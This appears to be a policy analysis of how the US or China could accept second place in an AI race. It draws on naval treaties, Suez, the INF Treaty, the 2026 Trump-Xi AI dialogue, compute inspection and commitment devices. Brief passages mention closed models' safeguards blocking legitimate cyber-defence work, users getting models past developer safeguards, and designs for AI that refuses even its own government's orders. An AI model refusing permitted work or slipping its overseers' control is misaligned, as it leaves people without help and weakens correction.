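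| Race | What China could claim | What the United States could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Developing AGI | Its models do nearly as well with far fewer chips | It has the most computing power and will retake the lead |
| Adopting AI across the economy | AI Plus has put AI into more factories, hospitals and ministries | Its businesses have more data centres to draw on |
| Dominating the global AI ecosystem | Developers everywhere build on its open models | The world depends on American chip designs and cloud services |
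| Gaining military and intelligence power | It can mass-produce drones and robots | Its forces have more combat experience and more allies |
| Avoiding a race to the bottom on safety | It keeps AI under human control | Its government tests the most powerful models for dangers |

China has done more to prepare such claims. Its AI Plus policy defines success partly by how widely people use AI. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts expect open models, though less powerful, to give their country lasting influence over the networks that others build. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) describes how China promotes the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI so that a few American companies do not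 dominate it. The organization's members could give China recognition even if Washington refused.

Some of the claims have substance. The head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told the United Nations Security Council in September that when his staff tried to use closed American models to defend against a cyberattack, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. A government whose models were a few months behind could reasonably argue that anyone can use and adapt them.

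An American president who fell behind would have to redefine success more abruptly, because the administration has defined it as winning the race. He would probably do best to emphasize computing power and chip design, since the American lead in both is large and easy to explain. Emphasizing safety would be more awkward because, although the government's AI Action Plan promises to put the United States at the forefront of testing advanced models for security risks, President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later China's president, Xi Jinping, stood beside Trump at the White House and spoke of keeping AI under human control.

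Military claims are the riskiest, because a leader who reassures the public by boasting of AI weapons also gives the rival a reason to arm. Claims about hospitals pose no such threat.

Jackson goes beyond public relations and argues that a country could lose the sprint to advanced AI and still gain more from it in the long run. Advanced AI will bring accidents, misuse and disruption as well as benefits, so a country's long-run gain is the benefits minus the damage. Suppose AI brings the leading state benefits of 100 a year and damage of 90, for a net gain of 10. The runner-up gets the same technology two years later but suffers 5 percent less damage because it manages the risks slightly better, so it gains 14.5 a year. Its accumulated total passes the leader's about six and a half years after the leader started. If the leader's damage is only 20 a year, though, the leader gains 80 a year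 and the runner-up 81, and catching up takes 162 years.

The argument is therefore strongest if advanced AI proves nearly as harmful as it is useful. It also assumes that the runner-up eventually gets the technology and that the leader does not use its head start to prevent this. Jackson found that neither the American nor the Chinese strategy treats managing AI risks as a source of national advantage. Either country could still adopt risk management as a measure of success without appearing to copy the other, and progress on it would do some good whoever was ahead.

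### What security officials would believe

Suppose the leading state's AI begins to improve itself quickly, and the losing state's intelligence service finds out. Its president or party leader says on television that the country leads the world in using AI. Many viewers may be satisfied, because they can see AI in their own hospitals and workplaces and have no easy way to judge a secret system abroad. But the officials responsible for submarines, missile launchers and military networks will still want to know what the rival's next system could do to them.

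Wide adoption of AI could partly make up for falling behind. A country that uses AI throughout its industry may be able to repair damaged networks faster, produce more weapons and turn a new model into useful equipment sooner. These advantages matter if Mazarr is right that discoveries will take years to become military power, but much less if the leader compresses a decade of progress into a year, because the technology the losing state had adopted would then be outdated.

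The example from the first section shows how persuading the public differs from persuading officials. Accepting second place brought a loss of 40 in security and 30 in political standing, a total of 70, against 60 for attacking. If a new measure of success satisfies the public and cuts the political loss to 10, the total falls to 50 and the government accepts second place. If the rival's self-improving AI then raises the expected security loss to 65, the government attacks even with no political loss. Only an argument that the officials themselves believe could lower the expected security loss. If they concluded that their deterrent would survive and put that loss at 45, the total would be 55, with the political loss still at 10, and the government would again accept second place.

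Outsiders can look for signs of what a leadership believes. Soviet speeches about space stations were a poor guide, and the secret lunar budget would have been a better one. Roytburg reports that looser American controls on chips were among Xi's main requests to Trump in September 2026. This suggests that Chinese leaders do not think adoption and open models are enough, although they also need chips to run AI for hundreds of millions of users. The most worrying sign for a leading state would be a rival that publicly played down advanced models while secretly building huge data centres to train them. The rival might only be hedging, as the Soviet Union was, but the leading state could easily take the public story for a deception.

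A comforting story would also be dangerous if it were false and officials believed it. A government convinced that adoption mattered most might fail to protect its nuclear forces and networks, and fail to press for guarantees while it still had something to bargain with. If a demonstration by the rival then showed that belief to be wrong, the government would go from calm to alarm within days, with fewer defences and less time to think than it could have had.

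## Agreements that make a one-sided concession look mutual

A government that redefines success still makes its concession alone. If its rival signs the same document and also gives something up, the losing government can tell its public that the two sides decided as equals. In 1922 negotiators compensated Japan for a smaller fleet with a promise about naval bases. In 1956 the United Nations took over a job that Britain and France said they had been doing. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to a single rule that required one of them to give up far more missiles than the other.

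### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap almost two million tons of battleships, some of them still under construction. The United States would scrap the most. The three countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy in February 1922. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

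Japan's navy had wanted 70 percent of the American total and got 60. Its planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be at least one and a half times as large as the defending fleet. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, too small to attack by that rule, but at 60 percent it would be 1.67 times as large, which was enough.

In return for the lower figure, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Japan accepted the same limit on Formosa and its other outlying islands. Without a strong base west of Hawaii, an American fleet would reach Japanese waters short of fuel and in need of repairs. If the crossing reduced its fighting strength by a fifth (an invented figure), its advantage would fall from 1.67 to 1.33, below the planners'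 threshold. The promise therefore made the deal look balanced and also had military value for Japan. Japan also kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had wanted to scrap and which Japanese schoolchildren had helped to pay for.

Katō Tomosaburō, the chief Japanese delegate, could defend the bargain at home because he was an admiral and the navy minister. The navy already took about a third of the national budget, and he thought Japan could not outbuild the United States or find another lender to finance a war against it. He overruled his chief naval adviser, Katō Kanji (no relation), who considered the lower ratio dangerous. When Katō Tomosaburō died in 1923, the treaty lost its most authoritative defender.

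In April 1930 the London Naval Treaty extended the limits to smaller warships. Japan got equality in submarines, 70 percent of the American tonnage in destroyers and light cruisers, and 60 percent in heavy cruisers. The United States agreed to build its heavy cruisers slowly enough for Japan to keep roughly a 70 percent ratio in that class until the treaty expired in 1936. Across all these types, Japan was allowed 69.75 percent of the American tonnage, a quarter of a point less than its navy had demanded.

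The backlash against the London treaty was nevertheless much worse than in 1922. Katō Kanji, by then chief of the naval staff, objected that civilians had overridden him on a question of defence. Critics, and then the main opposition party, accused the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces. A nationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo station that November, and he died the following August. In May 1932 naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, although he had attacked the treaty himself as opposition leader.

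In 1931, Herbert Yardley, a former chief of American codebreaking, revealed in a book that his office had read Tokyo's telegrams to its delegates during the Washington conference, so Hughes had known they would settle for 60 percent. The book also made the earlier treaty look worse, and it sold well in Japan, where opponents of the treaties could now say the Americans had never bargained in good faith.

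Japan's navy forced many of the treaties' supporters into retirement. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of another conference in London because the other powers would not accept equal limits. All the old limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

The treaties held off a battleship race for about 14 years, and other events, including the Depression and Japan's seizure of Manchuria, helped to destroy them. But the published ratio was an insult that nationalists could always quote, while the promise about bases was harder to explain to a crowd. Equal freedom to build also turned out to be worse for Japan than the ratio. Without limits, the United States could build as much as it liked, and Japanese planners foresaw having 30 percent of American strength in 1944, half of what the treaty had guaranteed them in battleships.

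### The United Nations force at Suez

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to attack Egypt, which it did on 29 October. They then sent their own forces, claiming they wanted to separate the two armies and protect the canal. They really wanted to take back the canal and, if possible, bring down Nasser.

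Britain and France's pretext, that they were keeping the peace, gave them a way out. On 1 November Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, told Parliament that nobody would be happier than his government if the United Nations took over that job. Lester Pearson, Canada's external affairs minister, proposed a UN force to do it. On 4 November the General Assembly asked for a plan for the force, with no votes against and Britain and France abstaining.

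Britain's need for money determined when it stopped fighting and withdrew. Britain had fixed the pound's value in dollars, so when traders sold pounds, the Bank of England had to buy them with its reserves. It lost $84 million in October and $279 million in November. The United States would not let Britain borrow from the International Monetary Fund to replace the money. Britain and France stopped fighting at midnight on 6 November, a day after their paratroops had landed, while Egypt still held most of the canal. The United States then withheld its help until they agreed to leave. Britain announced its withdrawal on 3 December, the Fund approved $1.3 billion in credit a week later, and the last British and French troops sailed before Christmas.

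The UN force had about 6,000 soldiers from ten countries, none of them permanent members of the Security Council, so the British and French could not stay on under a UN flag. Nasser had consented to the force, so he could present it as a guest and not as another occupier.

Financial pressure would probably have forced Britain out even without a UN force. The force mainly allowed the British and French governments to say they were handing over a task rather than abandoning it. Few people believed Eden's claim that he had stopped a war, and he resigned in January 1957, citing his health. But his party won the next election under Harold Macmillan, the chancellor who had warned the cabinet about the pound. Many French leaders concluded that they could not rely on their allies, and France continued developing its own nuclear weapons.

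The exit worked because the invaders had claimed an aim that someone else could take over. A government that threatened a rival's data centre because the system inside was unsafe could likewise stand down once neutral inspectors arrived. It would not have this exit if it had openly said it was trying to stay ahead, because inspectors could not take over that aim. A third party's help can also end. In May 1967 Nasser told the UN force to leave, and Egypt and Israel were at war again within three weeks.

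### The INF Treaty

In 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed that the Soviet Union scrap its intermediate-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe, and that the United States cancel the ones it planned to deploy there. Moscow refused to scrap existing missiles in return for a cancelled plan. The United States began installing its missiles in western Europe in late 1983, so by 1987 both countries had missiles to destroy.

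Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The difference in warheads was larger, because the main Soviet missile, the SS-20, carried three.

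The treaty didn't have to spell out that imbalance as a ratio, because both countries gave up all the missiles it covered. Both also accepted the same inspections. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah, with the right to check what came out of the gates for up to 13 years. West Germany owned 72 older missiles armed with American warheads, and Washington refused to include an ally's weapons in a treaty between two superpowers, so Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised separately to scrap them.

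Gorbachev also had security reasons to accept. The American missiles could hit the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes, whereas the Soviet missiles he gave up could not reach most of the United States. His generals still resented some of the terms, above all the loss of the SS-23, which they said had too short a range for the treaty to cover. Vladimir Putin later complained that the treaty amounted to unilateral disarmament because it left out missiles launched from ships and aircraft, where the United States was ahead. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

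The INF Treaty lasted more than 30 years, more than twice as long as the Washington treaty. Its equal rule for both sides was probably one reason, but the Soviet Union also wanted to spend less on arms, while Japan's navy wanted to spend more.

### The Trump-Xi summit of September 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but neither has yet agreed to give anything up. In mid-September 2026, officials held what China's commerce ministry called the two countries' first dialogue on AI, as part of their regular trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

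Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of the 24th, Donald Trump posted that "super intelligence", his new name for AI, would be a big topic, but that he and China both wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. A few hours later, Xi spoke about human control. Roytburg observes that Xi's remarks made Beijing look responsible, while Trump could claim that China shared his hands-off approach.

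After the summit, each government published its own list of results, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", which would meet "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". These are the seventh item in the ministry's list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

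*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese list never uses it. Trump could tell Americans that China had adopted his term, and Chinese readers would not know the question had come up. This difference is harmless because little depends on it, unlike the competing accounts of the Strait of Hormuz in the American deal with Iran.

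The summit set no limits on training, research or the number of chips either country may own, and China did not get the looser American chip controls it wanted. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

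A working channel could keep a rival from wrongly fearing retaliation after a laboratory accident. The government that had the accident could report it quickly and say that it suspects nobody. The channel would help much less if that government did suspect its rival, because the rival could only deny responsibility.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The talks involved no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*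 (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. According to the official Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI, and Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation (Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). On the same day, Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

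The next day, Bessent described a more specific result. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would greatly extend the agreement Joe Biden and Xi made two years earlier that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account doesn't mention the new agreement, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

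It is therefore unclear whether the dialogue met as planned. The leaders discussed AI in November, which might satisfy the American wording. But neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate session of the dialogue, an agreed list of incidents or a working channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

So far the agreements look mutual because they demand nothing of either country. They may still be useful later, because a government that needed to propose a halt could do so through officials who already met regularly. It would not have to request special talks, a step that O'Neill's work on honour suggests can itself look like weakness.

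### Shared danger as a reason to stop

A government that gives up superintelligence because it would endanger everyone has not obviously lost to anyone. Reagan and Gorbachev prepared for the INF Treaty in a similar way in 1985 by jointly declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". After that, a leader who gave up nuclear missiles could say he was acting on a principle both countries had accepted.

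The most detailed proposal of this kind for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In November 2025 Aaron Scher, David Abecassis (who had also criticised MAIM) and two colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition whose members would:

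- train no model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations;
- let inspectors monitor any training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴;
- move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, into registered buildings;
- ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

People could go on using existing models. The limit on training is low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times as much computation to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Companies in both countries have exceeded the limit, so both countries would have to stop something they do now. In this respect it resembles the INF Treaty's limit of zero. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

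The survey experiments on backing down suggest that voters in both countries might accept this reason, though Chinese voters probably would not if American threats seemed to have prompted the halt. Beijing should therefore present a halt as its own idea, and Washington should let it do so.

Leaders in both countries would have some support from experts. Prominent Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 jointly said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Roytburg reports that the heads of two American AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, asked the UN Security Council for shared rules in September 2026. Amodei suggested starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by ways for governments to check one another's promises and a global alert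 system. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. A president could point out that he was asking for no more than these executives had already proposed or said they would do.

Xi would find the argument easier to use than Trump would, because Xi has talked about human control for months. Trump has said he wants no new guardrails, because he wants to preserve the American lead. He would need a dramatic reason to change his mind, such as a serious accident, but a successor would not need one. Any leader would do better to make the argument before their country fell behind.

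### Why Beijing might distrust an American halt

Many Chinese commentators suspect that an American slowdown would be another way to contain China. Their suspicion is understandable, since the United States has the best models and most of the chips, and would keep both in a halt. It also restricts what China can buy. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its controls again and extended them to foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Some of the Americans who warn most loudly about AI, including Amodei, have also argued for strict limits on chip sales to China.

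Chinese officials and businesspeople have raised related objections for years. In 2023, when Elon Musk and others called for a six-month pause, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, replied that failing to develop AI was the greatest insecurity. That October, the Chinese government published principles for governing AI that opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". At the Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

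American sceptics have the opposite worry, that China would use a halt to catch up. Either side could be right, depending on what the halt covers. If the two countries stop training their largest models but keep building data centres, the trailing state can use the pause to reduce the leader's advantage in hardware. If they stop building data centres too, that advantage does not change. If they stop training while the leader continues to deny chips to its rival, the hardware gap grows during the pause, and the suspicious Chinese commentators would have a good case.

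The suspicion also affects domestic politics. If a Chinese leader signed an agreement that left his country behind, his critics could make the accusation Katō Kanji made in 1930, that civilians had signed away the nation's defence. An American president who signed one while China led would face the same accusation in the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority.

### Why an unequal freeze is hard to accept

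A freeze sounds fair because both governments promise to stop where they are, but it preserves any gap between them, which may be large. The following table compares a freeze with other rules that treat both states alike. The leading state starts with 100 units of computing power and the losing state with 20.

| Rule | Leading state keeps | Losing state keeps | Leading state gives up | Losing state gives up |
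|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both freeze | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Both cut by half | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Neither may exceed 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Both go to zero | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

The losing state would prefer the third rule, and the leading state would almost certainly refuse it. Halving leaves the ratio at five to one, even though it makes the leader look generous. Going to zero worked for missiles because both countries had other nuclear weapons, but neither state would give up all its AI chips, because its businesses and hospitals also depend on them.

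In 1972, an interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. President Richard Nixon could defend the unequal numbers because the agreement was due to last only five years and did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States was ahead in both. The inequality still bothered Congress, which approved the agreement but, at the urging of Senator Henry Jackson, asked that no later treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union.

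In AI the smaller number could be dangerous as well as embarrassing, because the same promise and inspections could protect the losing state much less than the leader. Suppose a decisive system takes a fixed amount of computation to build, and the leading state could build one in three months with its 100 units. The losing state, with 20 units, would need 15 months. If the leader cheated on the freeze, its rival would have less than three months to notice, decide what to do and act, while the leader would have more than a year if the losing state cheated.

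A losing state that understood this would ask for more than equal wording. It might want the leader to switch off some of its chips, or put them where restarting them would take months. In the example, if the leader could use only 25 of its 100 units without a long and visible effort, it would need a year to cheat. The losing state might also ask for a share of what AI produces during the freeze.

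### What inspectors would have to show

Officials in the losing state would need evidence that the leader had stopped, whatever their public believed. Inspectors would first have to find the chips, and could sensibly start counting at clusters of 16 H100s. Each H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a typical training run achieves around 40 percent of that. Sixteen would therefore need about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a few hidden in a basement would not matter much. A hidden data centre with 100,000 could pass the limit in about seven hours.

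For the same reason, occasional visits to declared sites would not be enough. Inspectors would have to monitor the chips' activity continuously, as the inspectors at Votkinsk watched the factory gates. But a missile is large and has to leave through a gate, while the same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a banned model in the afternoon. The inspectors would need equipment on the chips or the network that could tell these uses apart, and each government would want proof that the equipment was not stealing its companies' secrets and could not shut down its data centres.

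Inspectors would also have to look for progress that needs few chips. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that would take 27 times as many operations to train today. Either the limit would have to fall every year or the research would have to stop, which is why Scher and colleagues want to ban some of it. Research is much harder to inspect than hardware. Inspectors could interview scientists and protect people who reported violations, but they could never be sure that no small group was working in secret.

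The choice of inspectors would matter too. At Suez, the UN could keep the great powers out of its force because plenty of other countries had competent soldiers. Few countries outside the United States and China have many people who understand the largest AI systems, and most of those that do are American allies, so Beijing might not regard their citizens as neutral. The simplest solution may be to follow the INF Treaty, under which each side inspected the other and neither had to trust a third party's judgment.

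## Compensation and guarantees for the losing state

A government that fears for its country's survival needs more than inspections and equal wording. It may also want its rival, which will soon be much stronger, to provide money, technology, or protection, and it needs to believe that the rival will keep providing them once the rival no longer has to.

In the hard case of the two-state example, the losing state's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Fighting now is worth 4 to it, while accepting is worth only 1, even with no loss of face, because the leading state has no reason to share anything after this period. Peace requires later benefits worth 3.33, since 1 + 0.9 × 3.33 = 4. All later benefits are worth 10, so the losing state needs a guaranteed share of about a third.

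Promising a third would leave the leading state with 6, and it can expect no more than 5 from war. But the losing state has to believe the promise. If it sees only an even chance that the leading state will keep its word, the promised share must double to two-thirds. The leading state would then keep only 3, and might do better by fighting. If the losing state puts the chance below a third, even a promise of everything would not be enough.

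Few, if any, outsiders could enforce a promise to compensate or protect the losing state. The United States and China can both veto action by the UN Security Council, and no third country could compel either of them. Outside guarantees also have a poor record. In December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders as it gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The other two governments sent weapons, but they had never promised to fight. The rivals would therefore have to secure the promise themselves. The leading state can make breaking it impossible or harmful to itself, and the losing state can keep some means of self-protection.

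### How a leading state could bind itself

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reassure its rivals if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. Restraint here means a leading state's credible commitment not to "trample" other states, their term for using superior AI to threaten another state's survival. The leading state may still build the most powerful AI, because the commitment only limits its use. Patell and Guest write about an American lead, but most of their reasoning would also apply to a Chinese one.

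Two problems make such a commitment hard to believe. The power shift problem is that a penalty that seems large today may seem trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that a peaceful government may turn aggressive, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. In Patell and Guest's model, the losing state holds back from war only if the chance of such a change is at most *c*/*V*, where *c* is its loss from war now and *V* is its loss from being trampled later. If being trampled would be five times as bad as war, the limit is one in five.

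States often make their intentions believable by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

| Kind of cost | When the leading state pays | Example | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public vow | Probably too weak alone |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI obey rules | Fails |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing that spending every year | Fails |
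| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | More promising, but the sum must be huge |

A state can't prove peaceful intentions through sunk costs, because an aggressive state has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid a preventive war. Suppose avoiding war is worth 20 to either state, and the aggressive state expects to gain another 50 by dominating its rival afterwards. Both would make a gesture costing 15, but only the aggressive state would make one costing 25. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

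A penalty for breaking the promise works by changing what the leading state does. It doesn't reveal the state's intentions either, since both kinds of state would agree to it. In this example, a penalty above 50 would make even the aggressive state keep its promise. Public opinion is unlikely to impose one that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they gained from it, and foreign governments could do little to punish a state that dominated them. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment on East Asia which concluded that the risk to a state's reputation can make its assurances credible. But the 2021 experiment on American voters found no penalty for breaking a promise to stay out of a war.

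A more radical approach is a foreclosure guarantee, Patell and Guest's term for an action that would make trampling impossible. The leading state might build AI that cannot design devastating weapons or carry out crippling cyberattacks, or AI that can do these things but refuses, even when that state's own government asks. If the losing state were sure of this, it would have nothing to fear from the leader's AI.

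Nobody knows how to build such a system reliably, since users regularly get AI models to do things their developers tried to prevent. The losing state would also have to confirm that the models it knew about were harmless and that no secret ones existed. A harmless model might still help with ordinary research that led to a new weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits. Each generation of models would therefore have to preserve the guarantee in the next. Patell and Guest warn that this would make mistakes in an AI system's goals harder to correct, and that a malicious government could use the same method to entrench its own principles.

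### From model specifications to escrow

For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining many weak measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. The government could audit copies of AI systems that have this rule removed, limit who may use them and require a public process for changing the rule. It could also appoint military leaders with a record of caution about using force. Regular diplomacy would help with the type shift problem, because each meeting gives the rival fresh evidence about what the current leadership wants.

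Other measures would give Congress more control. The government could deny AI-derived weapons the status that lets the Pentagon tell only a handful of members of Congress about some secret weapons programmes. Congress could also insist on being consulted before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to leave the victim unable to retaliate. The wording of that requirement would have to cover AI-run attacks, which might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A 2014 bill on consultation covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

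Such reforms could also alarm the rival. A new law on AI-derived superweapons might suggest that the United States expected to have some soon. Patell and Guest think the benefits would probably outweigh this risk.

China would have fewer of these options if it led, because its legislature does not act as an independent check on the party leadership. It could make a declaration like its pledge, on the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, never to use nuclear weapons first. Many American strategists have never relied on that pledge, so Beijing would probably need physical or technical measures more than Washington would.

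Patell and Guest describe three such measures, all speculative. In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and keeps or destroys it if the owner breaks a promise. If the leading state got its assets back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack. AI chips might avoid this problem, because the leading state could house them abroad indefinitely and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy them if the leading state attacked its rival. However, this would only work if the leading state valued the chips more than domination, and it might capture them by force. The chips' exposure resembles the vulnerability MAIM depends on, except that the owner has agreed to it and a custodian decides when to act instead of a saboteur.

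Active shields are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. They would reassure a rival only if they made up much of the leading state's arsenal and nobody could trick them. An operator might fake an attack to unlock them, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A simpler restriction, such as a missile that disables itself on entering the rival's airspace, would be easier to check.

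Automatic degradation would lock or destroy some of the leading state's own assets if that state struck first, perhaps by cutting the power to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a partial precedent, a procedure that restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Even an automatic penalty may therefore depend on other countries to carry it out. A false alarm would be worse, since it could cripple a country that had attacked nobody.

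Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of these three measures today. They also think the near-term measures would probably not be enough to reassure a rival that was certain America was about to gain, and wanted to use, a decisive advantage.

### Why uncertainty makes the task easier

Governments are rarely certain that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the leading state will get one, or that it would use one to trample others. Suppose a losing state will tolerate a 20 percent chance of being trampled, and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the leading state would use a decisive advantage to trample it. If it is sure that the leading state will get such an advantage, the measures must reduce the 80 percent to 20. But if it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60 percent chance that the leading state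 would get it if so, the total risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24 percent. Reducing the 80 percent to 60 would be enough, because the total risk would fall to 18 percent.

Restraint may also need to last only until the losing state catches up or finds another way to protect itself, which makes modest measures more useful than they first appear. But one alarming intelligence report could end the uncertainty, and the stronger measures would take years to build.

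### Defences that the losing state controls

A losing state would have less need of promises if it could survive a hostile leader. Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium" and gives it four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each shows restraint in using what it builds.
- Each improves its intelligence about the other's progress, and about accidents and misuse.
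- Each keeps investing so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- Each makes its AI industry, infrastructure and society harder to disable.

Mazarr's promise binds the losing state as well as the leader. It protects the leader from preventive attack, while Patell and Guest's restraint protects the loser from domination, so each side would have something to offer the other. Mazarr doesn't expect promises alone to be enough, because the two countries distrust each other too much. He relies most on resilience. In his reading, the nuclear peace of the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and MAIM reverses this by relying on constant threats to attack first.

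Frelinger and Mueller draw on the same history for their Rideout strategy. They want the United States to make the AI industry more resilient and develop counters to new AI-enabled weapons as rivals invent them. The strategy aims to avoid disaster during the transition and keep as many options open as possible, whoever gets to advanced AI first.

In the two-state example, defences work by raising the losing state's future chance of winning. If they kept it at 0.3 instead of 0.1, the threat to fight would still be worth 2 next period. A promise would then have to supply only the remaining 1.33, or 13 percent of later benefits instead of a third. Above about 0.43, the losing state would need no promise. Defences may also make a race safer, because good defences make a small lead less useful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology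 Races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory.

Mazarr's strategy assumes that both countries can stay close in AI. If one falls far behind, it has to rely on resilience and its rival's restraint.

### Sharing the benefits of AI

The leading state could also offer the losing state a share of what AI produces. A state that expects such a share has less to lose by coming second. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing money, access to AI systems, and the resources needed to build them, such as chips, data and expertise. Most such proposals are meant for poorer countries, but the paper also suggests that a dominant United States might share some benefits with competitors to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive.

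Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024) distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Power-sharing makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the giver. Cheap medicines are a benefit, whereas a vote on how the leading state uses its most powerful AI is power. Justen expects that China would want power if the United States asked it to stop developing advanced AI, because otherwise the United States could take back the benefits and leave China with nothing.

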